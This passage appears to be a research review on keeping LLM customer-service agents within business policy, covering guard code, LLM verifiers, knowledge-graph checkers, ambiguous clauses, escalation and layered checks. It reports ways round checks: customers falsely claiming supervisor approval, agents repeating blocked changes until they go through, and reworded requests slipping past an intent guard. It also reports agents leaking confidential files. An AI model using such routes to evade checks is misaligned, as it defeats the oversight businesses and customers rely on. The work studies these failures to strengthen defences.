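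With the code in place, the share of executed changes that broke a rule fell from 66% to 3%, measured against a separate set of hand-written rules. The agent also made only a third as many changes. In the shop, the share fell from 31% to 7% and the number of changes barely fell, but the agent did not complete more tasks than it had without the code.

Code can check for confirmation if it receives the customer's messages, and this check accounted for 61% of the airline blocks. But someone has to decide what a "yes" covers. In *NOMOS* it covers one change, so a customer who approves two cancellations together has to confirm the second again. In FORGE's airline rules, a single "yes" covers everything that follows.

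Code always reaches the same verdict on the same facts, but a model may not, and it can also get simple facts wrong. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of 160 changes and compared its verdicts with those of their hand-written rules. Claude was wrong in 30 of the 77 disagreements, according to the conversation record. Four times it said a 23-hour-old booking was outside the 24-hour window. The hand-written rules were wrong in three disagreements, and nearly all the rest were about how to interpret the policy, especially what counts as confirmation.

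A customer can also try to persuade a verifier. Kang and colleagues tested this with simulated customers who insisted that a supervisor had already approved the request. PolicyGuard's pass^4 on refusal tasks fell from 1.00 to 0.88, still above the unguarded agent's 0.75. Such a claim would not affect guard code that reads only the booking record.

Both kinds of check can block actions that the policy allows. In *NOMOS*, a rule against changing the flights on a basic economy ticket also stopped customers from upgrading their cabin on the same flights, which the policy allows. Gemini, acting as PolicyGuard's verifier, rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because it was not the literal word "yes". The agent passed that task in all four attempts without a verifier, but only once with one. A programmer can fix the cabin rule permanently, whereas the company can only change the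 verifier's instructions and test whether the error becomes rarer.

The verifier also let through some calls that a lookup would have stopped. In one case, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card could cover a $192 fare difference, and the airline's software then rejected the payment because the balance was too low.

PolicyGuard increased the cost of 200 conversations with GPT 5.4 from $10.83 to $13.08, which adds about one cent per conversation. The delay may matter more to customers, averaging 13 seconds per conversation with GPT 5.4 and 45 seconds with Gemini. Using the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the verifier removed nearly all of the delay for GPT 5.4 but halved the gain in pass^4.

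Like gates, ToolGuard and PolicyGuard act only on proposed calls, so they miss an agent that promises a refund in a message or wrongly refuses to give one.

### Errors in the translation

Generated rules need checking before anyone uses them, because code applies a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. In *NOMOS*, the model read the airline's policy five times and proposed 79 rules, many of them duplicates. Of these, 37% could not work as written or applied to the wrong tools. Of the 53 rules proposed for the shop, 13% had the same problems. In a separate test, when the researchers turned off all their checks and kept whatever the model produced, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five shop rules could not function.

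The shop policy included an instruction to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools used for authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. A simple program can find this kind of error by checking whether a rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy it. It can also find rules that depend on an argument the tool does not have.

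A rule can pass those checks and still have the wrong meaning. The phone company's policy tells the agent to make sure a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The model reversed this and prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by running the rules over old conversations in which the unguarded agent had succeeded. The reversed rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

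The checklist in PolicyGuard had errors too. Kang and colleagues compared it with the airline's policy and found that it stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and 8 partly, and omitted one. It also allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four. The verifier can catch such mistakes because it also has the original policy, but it may miss them. In later work on PolicyGuide, Kang and colleagues warn that generated workflows can add restrictions that the policy does not support, and say that the policy's owners should review them.

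A model can translate a short policy into checks accurately. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model wrote 16 airline rules in a single call, and they gave the expected answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. Checking the rules against old conversations mainly exposes rules that block too much, so hand-written tests are needed too. If the model leaves out the rule about insurance, for example, the omission blocks nothing in the old conversations and goes unnoticed unless someone compares the rules with the policy line by line.

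## What happens when the policy is ambiguous or the deciding facts are out of sight?

An agent can follow every instruction it has and still break the policy. The policy may forbid an action because of a fact recorded in a system the agent can't read, or its wording may support two different answers. Stricter prompts, gates and guards don't solve either problem by themselves, because they depend on the facts and wording they are given.

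### Violations the agent cannot see

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an employee who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the assistant shares all three. The sheet is really a headcount plan that HR left there temporarily, and only HR and managers may read it. Neither the file's name nor the tool's response reveals this.

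Sometimes the agent's tools never return the deciding fact, unlike in a near-miss, where the agent skips a lookup that would have settled the matter. Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, built 120 office tasks around this problem. Sixty contain a hidden violation of one of eight kinds, and the other 60 are similar but harmless.

| Category | What the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Context boundary | The conversation began in an internal channel, so its content must not go to outsiders |
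| Text-output leakage | A figure that the user typed, and that the agent puts in an email, is confidential |
| Oversharing | One file in a shared folder is restricted |
| Audience restriction | Only certain people may receive the document |
| Accumulated session leakage | A report it read earlier, and now summarises for a partner, is confidential |
| Cross-context dataflow | The document is confidential even from the outside company it discusses |
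| High-value resource | The email thread it is deleting belongs to a live legal case |
| Temporal validity | The recipient has left, or the contract with them has expired |

Five models attempted every task, and annotators read all 600 records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest violation rate, with violations in 54 of the 60 risky tasks (90%). GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 nano had the highest, with violations in 59 (98%). These rates are probably close to a worst case, because the prompt contained no policy and included instructions to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions.

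Wu and Gong then added general rules to the prompt, still without saying which files or people they applied to. The overall violation rate fell from 95.3% to 40.7%, but it ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. A model can't work out from general rules which file is restricted, so the improvement probably came from greater caution. Wu and Gong didn't count how often the agents refused harmless requests, so we don't know how much that caution reduced the agents' usefulness.

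### Giving a checker the missing facts

Wu and Gong also built a checker called Sentinel. It uses a knowledge graph, which is a database of people, documents, projects and the links between them. The graph also has labels, such as who may read each document. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel adds the action's effects to a temporary copy of the graph and tests the result against seven rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

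Suppose the agent has read a brochure meant for partners and a confidential financial report, and is about to email a summary of both to a partner. Sentinel links each document to the recipient. The link from the financial report breaks the rule against sending internal information outside the company, so Sentinel blocks the email. A check on each step alone would have missed this, because reading either document was harmless by itself.

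On the recorded runs, Sentinel blocked 267 of the 304 violations and raised five false alarms, for an accuracy of 93%. Software that looked only for suspicious words and figures caught 40% of the violations. Ten of Sentinel's 37 misses triggered a request for clarification, but the study didn't count these as successes.

These results show what is possible with complete data. Wu and Gong's graph contained every fact the rules needed, and they wrote the rules for the same eight categories they tested. When they removed 10% of the people and documents at random, Sentinel caught 87% of the violations it had caught with the full graph, and when they removed half, it caught 52%. When they deleted only the labels that mark people and documents as internal or external, it caught 40%.

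A real company has much of this information, but it is spread across staff directories, document systems and project records. Someone has to connect those systems, add missing labels, and keep everything up to date, so that a contractor who left yesterday is inactive in the graph today.

An airline could have the same problem with refunds. Suppose a travel agency sold the customer's ticket, and under its contract with the airline only the agency may refund it. If `get_reservation_details` doesn't return the seller, the agent and a guard that reads the same record will both approve the cancellation. Asking the customer to confirm won't help, because she doesn't know about the contract either. The airline would have to add the seller to the record or let the guard query the sales system. It can look for such gaps in advance by listing which system holds the fact each rule depends on.

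### Clauses with more than one defensible reading

Complete data doesn't help if the policy can be read in more than one way. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, defines a loophole as a point where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the policy's text. Cao's audit starts with the policy alone, checking whether each clause covers the situation, handles edge cases, fits with the other clauses and relies on unstated assumptions. It then checks whether the agent relied on an unclear clause in the conversations it failed, and whether a competent person could have made the same decision.

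Cao found 15 loopholes in τ²-bench's airline policy and two in its shop policy. Five of the airline loopholes affected seven of the 50 tasks. One of these concerns a customer who complains about a delay. The policy allows the agent to offer her a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", which leaves it unclear whether she qualifies if she keeps her booking. She qualifies under the answer key, but GPT-5 usually treated her as ineligible. In one run it changed her flights to meet the condition, then issued a certificate for the amount in the key. The run scored zero because her flights no longer matched the key.

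| Model | Success on the 7 affected tasks | Success on the other 43 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

Leaving out the affected tasks raises GPT-5's overall score from 60.0% to 64.5% and the other two scores by less than a point. Part of the gap comes from how Cao chose the tasks, since a task could count as affected only if an agent had failed it at least once. The individual cases, such as the $150 certificate that scored zero, are better evidence that the answer key was at fault.

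None of the 114 shop tasks were affected, because the shop's software enforces one answer where the policy is unclear. For example, the policy doesn't say whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but the software rejects any further change. The airline's tools don't check whether a ticket qualifies for cancellation, so the outcome depends on how the agent reads the policy. The airline's policy is also more complicated, and comparing two businesses can't show which difference matters more.

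Sierra revised all seven tasks in τ³-bench without changing the policy. Two of them depend on whether a customer may upgrade a basic economy ticket to change its flights. In the revised versions, one customer asks to do this and is allowed to, while the other refuses to upgrade. The question therefore doesn't arise in the second task, although Cao calls the two results opposite answers. An airline using this policy would still have to decide whether to allow such upgrades.

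### One cancellation clause under two readings

The airline's policy also allows a customer to cancel if "it is a business flight". Cao notes that this could mean a ticket originally booked in business class or one that is in business class now. None of the seven affected tasks tests this ambiguity, but the policy lets the customer with the uninsured, three-day-old economy ticket change cabin. Whether she could move to business class and then cancel depends on which reading is correct.

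Say she paid $200 for her economy ticket and an upgrade costs $300. If the current cabin counts, she can upgrade, cancel and get $500 back, including the $200 she couldn't have recovered under the economy rules. If the original cabin counts, she can't cancel, and she has spent $300 on an upgrade she didn't want. The agent therefore has to determine which cabin counts before it sells her the upgrade.

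Each method of control can settle this question without anyone noticing, or in a way that people can see and correct.

| Method | Silent choice | Open choice |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model picks a reading in each conversation and may pick the other one next time | The policy's owner adds "A flight counts as business only if the customer first booked it in business" |
| Gate | The programmer tests the `cabin` field, which holds the current cabin, so upgraded tickets pass | The workflow has a separate path for upgraded tickets, and the owner approves where it leads |
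| Code check | The line `if the cabin is business: ALLOW` has the same effect | The guard tests the cabin at booking, a comment records who chose this reading, and the agent receives the reason for a refusal |

The cancellation guard shown earlier contains that line, so it applies the lenient reading. A Policy Card with the condition `cabin == 'business'` does the same, and the validator would accept it. Code at least treats every customer alike, but it also gives the refund to everyone who learns to upgrade and then cancel. Enforcing the strict reading requires a record of the original cabin. If the airline overwrites that field when a customer upgrades, the guard can't check which cabin the customer first booked.

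Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" to mean a model's choice of a single meaning where several are legitimate. They accept that a model often has to choose, but they worry that its answer lacks what institutions usually provide when they settle a disputed meaning: a known procedure, a named author and a way to object. The open choices in the table restore some of this, since a customer or manager can find the rule and challenge it.

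### How much answers vary under a real policy

Real policies can leave agents a lot of discretion. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return requests around points that Amazon's returns policy leaves unclear, such as what counts as "unused". They combined each request with ten simulated customers and gave the 400 scenarios to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B. The agent's options included a full or partial refund, a replacement, a refusal and a transfer to a person.

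All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios. Outcomes also often differed between two runs of the same model on the same scenario. They matched 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 and only 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Some of this variation came from the simulated customer, who also behaved differently each time. The researchers didn't measure agreement on clear cases, so the figures don't show how much of the disagreement the policy caused. Human annotators also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were reasonable in a sample of ten tasks.

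The agent's persona also affected its decisions. With all four models, agents given a "very helpful" persona refused fewer refunds than agents given a "direct" one. A company that edits the tone of its system prompt may therefore change its refund decisions without meaning to.

### Asking the policy's owner

The most direct remedy is to ask the policy's owner what the clause means, and then rewrite it. Borkakoty and colleagues tested clearer wording on 80 of their scenarios, using a model to score the conversations. The clearer wording raised the average score on every measure and also did better than a block of fixed rules that dictated the outcome.

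Rewriting a rule can also make judgements more consistent. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had a panel of models judge whether responses in 5,000 scenarios complied with general rules of conduct. The models agreed more often after the researchers revised the ambiguous rules, and when the prompt told them how to interpret a rule. Agreement doesn't prove that a reading is the intended one, so a company still needs the owner's decision. But it could find the clauses that need a decision by running several models on sample requests and looking for disagreement. Tests that contradict each other while an optimiser refines a prompt, as in Rehan's experiments, are another sign of an unclear clause.

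Cao proposes new policy sentences to close loopholes that affected airline tasks. One states that the airline pays compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. Unlike a correction to a single test, a change like this covers every future customer. Cao didn't rerun the agents with the new sentences.

The owner could also attach decided examples to a clause, such as "upgraded from economy yesterday: does not qualify". Courts do something similar when they follow earlier rulings. He and colleagues describe this as a way to narrow the range of acceptable readings, but they didn't test it on models. Examples seem most useful for words like "unused", where no short definition will cover every product.

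### Passing the case to a person

Some requests will arrive before the owner has decided. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when an agent should hand a decision to a person. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of the person's time. Acting alone costs (1 − p)c_w on average, so escalating is cheaper when

(1 − p)c_w > c_l, which means p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

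If a wrong refund costs $200 and a review costs $10, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 95% sure.

Models don't follow this rule unaided. The researchers tested eight of them on decisions such as loan approvals and told each how accurate its prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini tended to act alone once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, and GPT-5-nano only at about 91%. Stating the relative costs and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions about escalating from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training a small Qwen model on worked calculations brought its share close to 100%, but the share fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure.

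A customer-service agent rarely has such a figure. If the clause is ambiguous, p has no clear value until someone decides what the clause means. If the deciding fact is hidden, as in the onboarding folder, the agent may be nearly certain and still be wrong.

Agents also often fail to ask when they should. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague who knew the answers. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

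| Model | Database tasks, all details given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, all details given | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |

The test is demanding because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. Even so, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps in the database tasks, while Claude asked about 61%. Trinh and colleagues improved a smaller model by rewarding it for relevant questions, and the improvement carried over between the two kinds of task.

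When software can recognise the unclear case, an airline doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement. For example, a gate could send every cancellation of an upgraded ticket to staff until the owner has clarified the clause. The staff's decisions could then become the examples attached to the rule. The instruction to escalate also needs careful wording. τ²-bench's airline agent must transfer requests it cannot handle, and Cao points out that this could mean requests the system can't carry out or ones the policy forbids.

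### Tests that conflict with the policy

An unclear policy also makes it harder to write correct tests. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had language models rate from 1 to 10 how well each test's expected behaviour fits the policy. One generated airline test required the agent to offer travel insurance to a customer who had already booked, which the policy forbids, so an agent that followed the policy would have failed.

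The airline tasks in τ³-bench averaged 5.28 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 3.80 with GPT-5.4. The judges deducted points for every required step missing from a task's answer key, and the keys often state only the final outcome, so these averages don't mean that half the tasks are wrong. Koren and colleagues didn't count the faulty tests or measure how correcting them would change agents' scores. They found that only 31% to 46% of the policy's rules were challenged by at least three tasks, so a good score is little evidence that an agent follows the rest.

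*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to catch errors in a test before adding it to a benchmark. A language model writes each test's checks, such as "the agent never calls `cancel_reservation` for this booking". Separately, it writes a formal model of the relevant part of the policy, which specifies when each tool call is allowed and what it changes. If the solver finds a sequence of calls that passes the checks but breaks the formal model, this suggests that a check is missing. If it finds a sequence that the formal model allows but exactly one check rejects, this suggests that the check is too strict. A language model proposes repairs for up to five rounds, and a person can review any problems that remain.

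The method produced 703 tests from six sets of rules, including τ²-bench's three policies, and 285 remained after filtering. The researchers read all the tests that passed the solver and removed a few with practical faults, such as a check that demanded one exact string. They found no case where the model had made the same mistake in both versions.

Such a mistake is still possible, because the solver compares the two versions with each other, not with the original document. If the model takes "business flight" to mean the current cabin both times, the versions agree and the test will reward an agent that refunds the upgraded ticket. Only someone who knows what the airline intended would notice the mistake. The solver also searched only sequences of up to 16 calls.

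## What does each layer add when they are combined?

Prompts, workflows and checks fail in different ways, so an organisation might expect to do best by using all three. How much each one adds depends on what the others already catch. In August 2026, Kang and colleagues published PolicyGuide, which combines all three, and they tested it both whole and with parts removed.

### How PolicyGuide works

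The agent has the policy in its system prompt as usual. Before deployment, GPT 5.4 turns the policy and the list of tools into a workflow graph, which is a flowchart with a condition for completing each step. The airline's graph has 158 steps. Software checks each graph for faults such as unreachable steps. The researchers also compared the graphs with the policies by hand, but did not edit the graphs.

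A verifier runs after each customer message, before the agent replies. It reads the policy, the graph, the conversation and a saved record of how far each of the customer's requests has got. It moves through the graph from the saved position until it reaches a step whose condition has not been met. It then writes the agent a note about what to do next, and ordinary code stores the new position.

For the customer who wants to cancel the ticket she bought this morning, the agent might first get a note to open her booking. Once the record shows that the ticket qualifies, the next note would be to ask her to confirm. The booking time must come from a tool response, but her own message is enough to establish consent. If the agent tries to cancel too early, software removes the call and runs the verifier again.

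The table gives pass^4 with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier.

| Tasks | Policy in the prompt only | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | PolicyGuide's gain over the prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 16 points (2 to 30) |
| Shop (114) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 2 points (−7 to 10.5) |
| Phone company (114) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 42 points (32 to 53) |

The gain was largest for the phone company, whose troubleshooting manual prescribes long sequences of steps. The shop's rules are mostly conditions that the agent can check in any order, and the gain there could easily be due to chance.

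On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard, the verifier that runs only before state-changing calls, could also have been due to chance. PolicyGuide scored higher on permitted tasks (0.35 against 0.19) but lower on refusals (0.92 against 1.00). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, both systems scored 0.78.

The phone company result may also depend on how the researchers configured the agent. Without a guide, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 38% of single attempts, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 98.9% for the same model on τ²-bench's phone company tasks. The two set-ups differ, and a large part of the gap could come from settings such as how much the model reasons before it replies. A company should therefore test its agent with better settings before paying for a guide.

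### What the graph and the verifier contribute

Kang and colleagues tested two reduced versions to separate the effects of the parts. In the first, the agent had the graph in its own prompt, with no verifier, saved position or blocking. The second kept the verifier and its notes but replaced the graph with the raw policy. The table shows pass^4 for all 50 airline tasks and for sets of 40 tasks from the other two businesses.

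| Version | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 0.460 | 0.575 | 0.250 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 0.480 | 0.350 | 0.325 |
| Verifier with the raw policy | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.350 |
| Verifier with the graph (PolicyGuide) | 0.620 | 0.725 | 0.675 |

The graph and the verifier helped much more together than separately. On the phone company's tasks, the graph alone added 7.5 points and the verifier alone added 10, but the two together added 42.5. The difference was largest on the 19 permitted tasks. With both components, the agent passed 13 of these tasks in all four attempts, compared with only one when it had either component alone or neither. A likely reason is that the graph lets the verifier record an exact position in a long procedure and resume from there.

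In the shop, the agent completed nine fewer of the 40 tasks when the graph was in its prompt. In the LangGraph comparison, by contrast, putting the whole procedure in the prompt worked better than external steps, but that comparison used a different model and agents without tools. The shop's graph turned a fairly simple set of rules into 104 steps, which may have made them harder to follow.

The full system's score of 0.725 in the shop should also be read with some caution. The system passed six more of these 40 tasks than the unguided agent, but only two more across all 114. If the figures come from the same runs, it passed four fewer of the other 74 tasks than the unguided agent.

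### Right outcomes reached by the wrong steps

Two of the researchers also used the policy to list the steps each phone company task required and their required order. They each wrote a list separately, then compared and combined the two. The next table shows the results of checking 160 runs of each system against the combined list.

| Version | Right outcome | Right outcome and all required steps in order |
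|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 79 | 28 (17.5%) |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 (13.1%) |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 (39.4%) |
| Verifier with the raw policy | 104 | 68 (42.5%) |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 (56.2%) |

Adding the graph to the prompt did not increase how often the agent reached the right outcome, but it more than doubled how often the agent followed the full procedure. PolicyGuide did best on both measures, though a step was still missing or misplaced in 52 of its 142 right outcomes.

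The overall shop results don't show that the agent also skipped required lookups less often. Among successful conversations on permitted tasks, the share of changes made without a required lookup fell from 47.6% to 34.7% in the shop tests and from 25.4% to 15.6% in the airline tests.

PolicyGuide also let through fewer forbidden changes than PolicyGuard or the unguided agent when simulated airline customers tried to manipulate the agent.

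### When a check has to run

Kang and colleagues prove that a check that never makes a mistake, and that the agent cannot get around, keeps the whole procedure valid in every conversation only if it runs before every possible first deviation. A first deviation is the step at which the agent first breaks the procedure, after which nothing it does can make the conversation compliant. If the check does not cover one of these steps, the agent could deviate there unchecked, and a later check could not undo it.

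An agent can first deviate from policy in a message as well as in a tool call. For example, the phone company's agent must check that a bill shows as paid before telling the customer that it is. PolicyGuard cannot stop the agent from telling the customer too early, because the message changes no records.

PolicyGuide covers more of these steps, but not all. Suppose the customer writes that she has accepted a payment request. The verifier runs and authorises `make_payment`. The agent makes the call, then tells her the bill is paid without checking that the payment went through. The verifier does not run between the payment and the message, so it cannot catch the mistake. Running it before every message and tool call would cover this step but use more compute.

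PolicyGuide also does not meet the theorem's other assumptions. The agent can ignore the system's notes, and the system's block stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message. When the researchers forced the agent to repeat a blocked change in 13 saved situations, every repeat went through. The system also lets the agent continue if the verifier fails to run. An airline that must never issue a certain kind of refund would still need a guard that blocks every attempt. Kang and colleagues suggest adding such a guard but did not test the combination.

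The verifier makes mistakes too. PolicyGuide failed to reach the right outcome in 18 of the 160 phone company runs. In ten of these, the verifier told the agent to transfer the customer to a person even though the policy offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent said a transfer was needed but did not transfer the customer before the next check.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a check misses 10% of improper requests, and the airline adds another that also misses 10%. An improper request gets through only if both miss it:

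share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses.

If two checks each miss 10% of violations and fail independently, the second catches 90% of what the first missed, and together they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. If the second catches only half of what the first missed, together they miss 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%, even though the second check is just as accurate on its own.

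Wrongful blocks add up in the other direction, because either check can stop a valid request. If each wrongly blocks 5% of valid requests, independently of the other, together they block

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

Suppose the airline receives 10,000 cancellation requests, of which 1,000 are improper. With one check, 100 improper cancellations get through and 450 valid ones are blocked. Adding the second check stops another 50 to 90 improper cancellations but blocks about 430 more valid ones. The airline could instead block a request only when both checks flag it. If the checks' errors were independent, wrongful blocks would fall to 0.25% of valid requests, but missed violations would rise to 19% of improper ones.

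A wrongful block does less harm if the agent can correct the problem and try again, so PolicyGuard explains what is missing. PolicyGuide's results for permitted tasks suggest that guidance given before the agent acts can also increase the number of valid requests it completes. This arithmetic therefore applies only to checks that accept or reject and do nothing else.

### Checks that miss the same violations

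*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks miss the same actions. It used 560 actions that an agent should not be allowed to take, such as deleting a production database. Four language models judged each action, and a program compared the action's text with 174 fixed rules.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
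|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges together came close to the 5% case above, while the rules and the judge together performed almost as well as they would if their errors were independent. The rules were slightly less accurate than a second judge, but adding them to the first judge helped more.

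A check's performance alone is a poor guide to what it will add to other checks. One extra set of rules reduced the program's own misses by a fifth but added nothing to any group of three model judges, because the judges had already caught all the relevant cases. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself but caught a few that groups of three judges had missed. Before buying another check, an airline could test it on the violations that its current checks missed.

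The measured benefit of adding the fixed rules depends on how Yang scored cases that some judges sent to a person for review. When Yang counted these cases as missed, adding the fixed rules to each possible group of three judges caught 86 more cases in total, compared with 22 for adding the fourth judge. When Yang counted them as caught, the figures were 31 and 21.

These results come from written examples about computer systems, not from customer conversations. The program's developers had also revised its rules in response to some of the examples. On a separate set of examples about areas the rules did not target, the program missed 53%. Nobody in the test tried to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

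Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2 votes. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of questions.

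The overlap tends to be greater between similar models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. This matters for PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide because their main tests used the same model as agent and verifier. A verifier that misreads a refund clause the same way the agent does will approve the mistake. A code check that a person has compared with the policy is less likely to share that misreading, though it can have its own errors.

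### Salesforce's six levels of control

Companies that sell agent software also recommend layering controls. Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at Salesforce, describe six levels of control for its Agentforce platform. The airline examples below show how each level might apply.

| Level | What the company adds | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptions of jobs and actions, but no instructions | The model picks the cancellation action because its description fits the request |
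| 2 | Written instructions | "Check the policy before changing a booking" |
| 3 | Documents and data for the agent to retrieve | The article on cancellations |
| 4 | Stored values that control which actions are available | The agent cannot cancel until software has recorded that the ticket qualifies |
| 5 | Actions that run a fixed series of steps | One action cancels the ticket, pays the refund and emails a receipt |
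| 6 | Agent Script, which fixes parts of the agent's decisions in code | An identity check runs before the model writes anything |

At the first three levels, compliance with the policy depends on the model, but from level 4, software can enforce parts of it. Kharrat and van Leuken recommend starting with levels 1 to 5, reading the logs, and scripting only the workflows where the agent is unreliable. As a rule of thumb, they suggest moving any sequence of more than three steps out of the instructions and into code.

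They also describe a "deterministic sandwich". In an airline's version, a script would check the customer's identity, the model would handle her problem more freely, and another script would make sure she received a survey at the end. They warn that scripting everything would turn the agent into an old-fashioned chatbot.

This design advice comes without measurements, so it cannot show how much each level improves compliance. Salesforce's own shift towards fixed rules is consistent with the advice, but it reflects the seller's judgement and is not a test.

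Kharrat and van Leuken state that the model cannot reword a scripted disclaimer, but in their examples, the disclaimer is written in the same notation as text sent to the model as a prompt. A company legally required to show exact wording should therefore test that customers receive it unchanged.

### IBM's five checkpoints

IBM's open-source agent CUGA has a policy system that can intervene at five points. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens at each point, and the last column shows how each applies to the airline.

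| Checkpoint | What it does | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent Guard | Stops a forbidden request before the agent starts | Blocks a request to cancel someone else's ticket |
| Playbook | Adds relevant steps to the prompt | Supplies the cancellation procedure when a customer asks to cancel |
| Tool Guide | Adds advice to a tool's description | States that `cancel_reservation` requires confirmation |
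| Tool Approval | Pauses a sensitive action until a person approves it | Sends a proposed cancellation to staff |
| Output Formatter | Puts the answer into a set form | Shows the refund amount and date in a fixed layout |

Their demonstration shows how a later layer can catch what an earlier one misses. When a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, the Intent Guard stops the request. A reworded version gets past the guard, and the agent writes code to delete a database, but Tool Approval pauses the action before it runs.

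Shlomov and colleagues tested the system on 27 health-insurance tasks and 26 business tasks, mostly questions about recruitment data. Across three models, the policies raised success rates by 15 to 38 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B went from 75% to 100% on the insurance tasks, and GPT-4.1 went from 28.5% to 66.2% on the business tasks.

As policies were added in stages, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the business tasks rose from 46.2% with none to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with all five. Four of the five were playbooks and the other was a tool guide, so the experiment tested extra text for the model to read, not checkpoints that block a request or wait for a person. One policy is described as an Intent Guard in the paper's main text but as a playbook in its detailed list.

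The policies also addressed failures on the same tasks used for scoring. In one task, a user asked how many candidates the company usually gets, and the agent gave the total instead of the average. A policy saying that such questions call for an average fixed that task in all three runs. This shows IBM's system can correct a known mistake, but hidden tasks would be needed to show that its policies help with new ones. IBM staff wrote the policies and ran the tests, so an outside trial would also be valuable.

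### What the layers cost

With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuide's verifier ran 7 to 11 times per conversation and cost $0.34 to $0.56 in total. PolicyGuard added about one cent to an airline conversation that cost roughly five cents without it. The last column below shows the added cost divided by the increase in single-attempt success rate.

| System and tasks | Added cost per conversation | Increase in success rate | Cost of each extra success |
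|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard, airline | $0.01 | 7 points | $0.16 |
| PolicyGuide, airline | $0.40 | 13.5 points | $3 |
| PolicyGuide, phone company | $0.56 | 48 points | $1.20 |
| PolicyGuide, shop | $0.34 | 1 point | Nearly $40 |

The shop's figure is very uncertain because the gain may not be real. For the airline, $3 is small compared with a wrong $200 refund, but PolicyGuard gives about half the improvement for far less money. The case for the more expensive system is strong only for the phone company, because its procedures are long.

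The added delay may be more noticeable to customers than the added cost is to the company. PolicyGuide made conversations take about five and a half times as long. An airline conversation went from 36 seconds to about three and a half minutes, including the time the simulated customer took to reply. That is roughly 23 extra seconds per verifier call, which a customer might accept in a written chat but not on the phone. About 70% of the verifier's cost came from the long explanations it wrote while working through the graph, so a shorter format could make it cheaper and faster.

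IBM's policies multiplied token use by 1.5 to 3.3. The largest increase was for GPT-4.1 on the business tasks, from 2.7 million to 8.8 million tokens.

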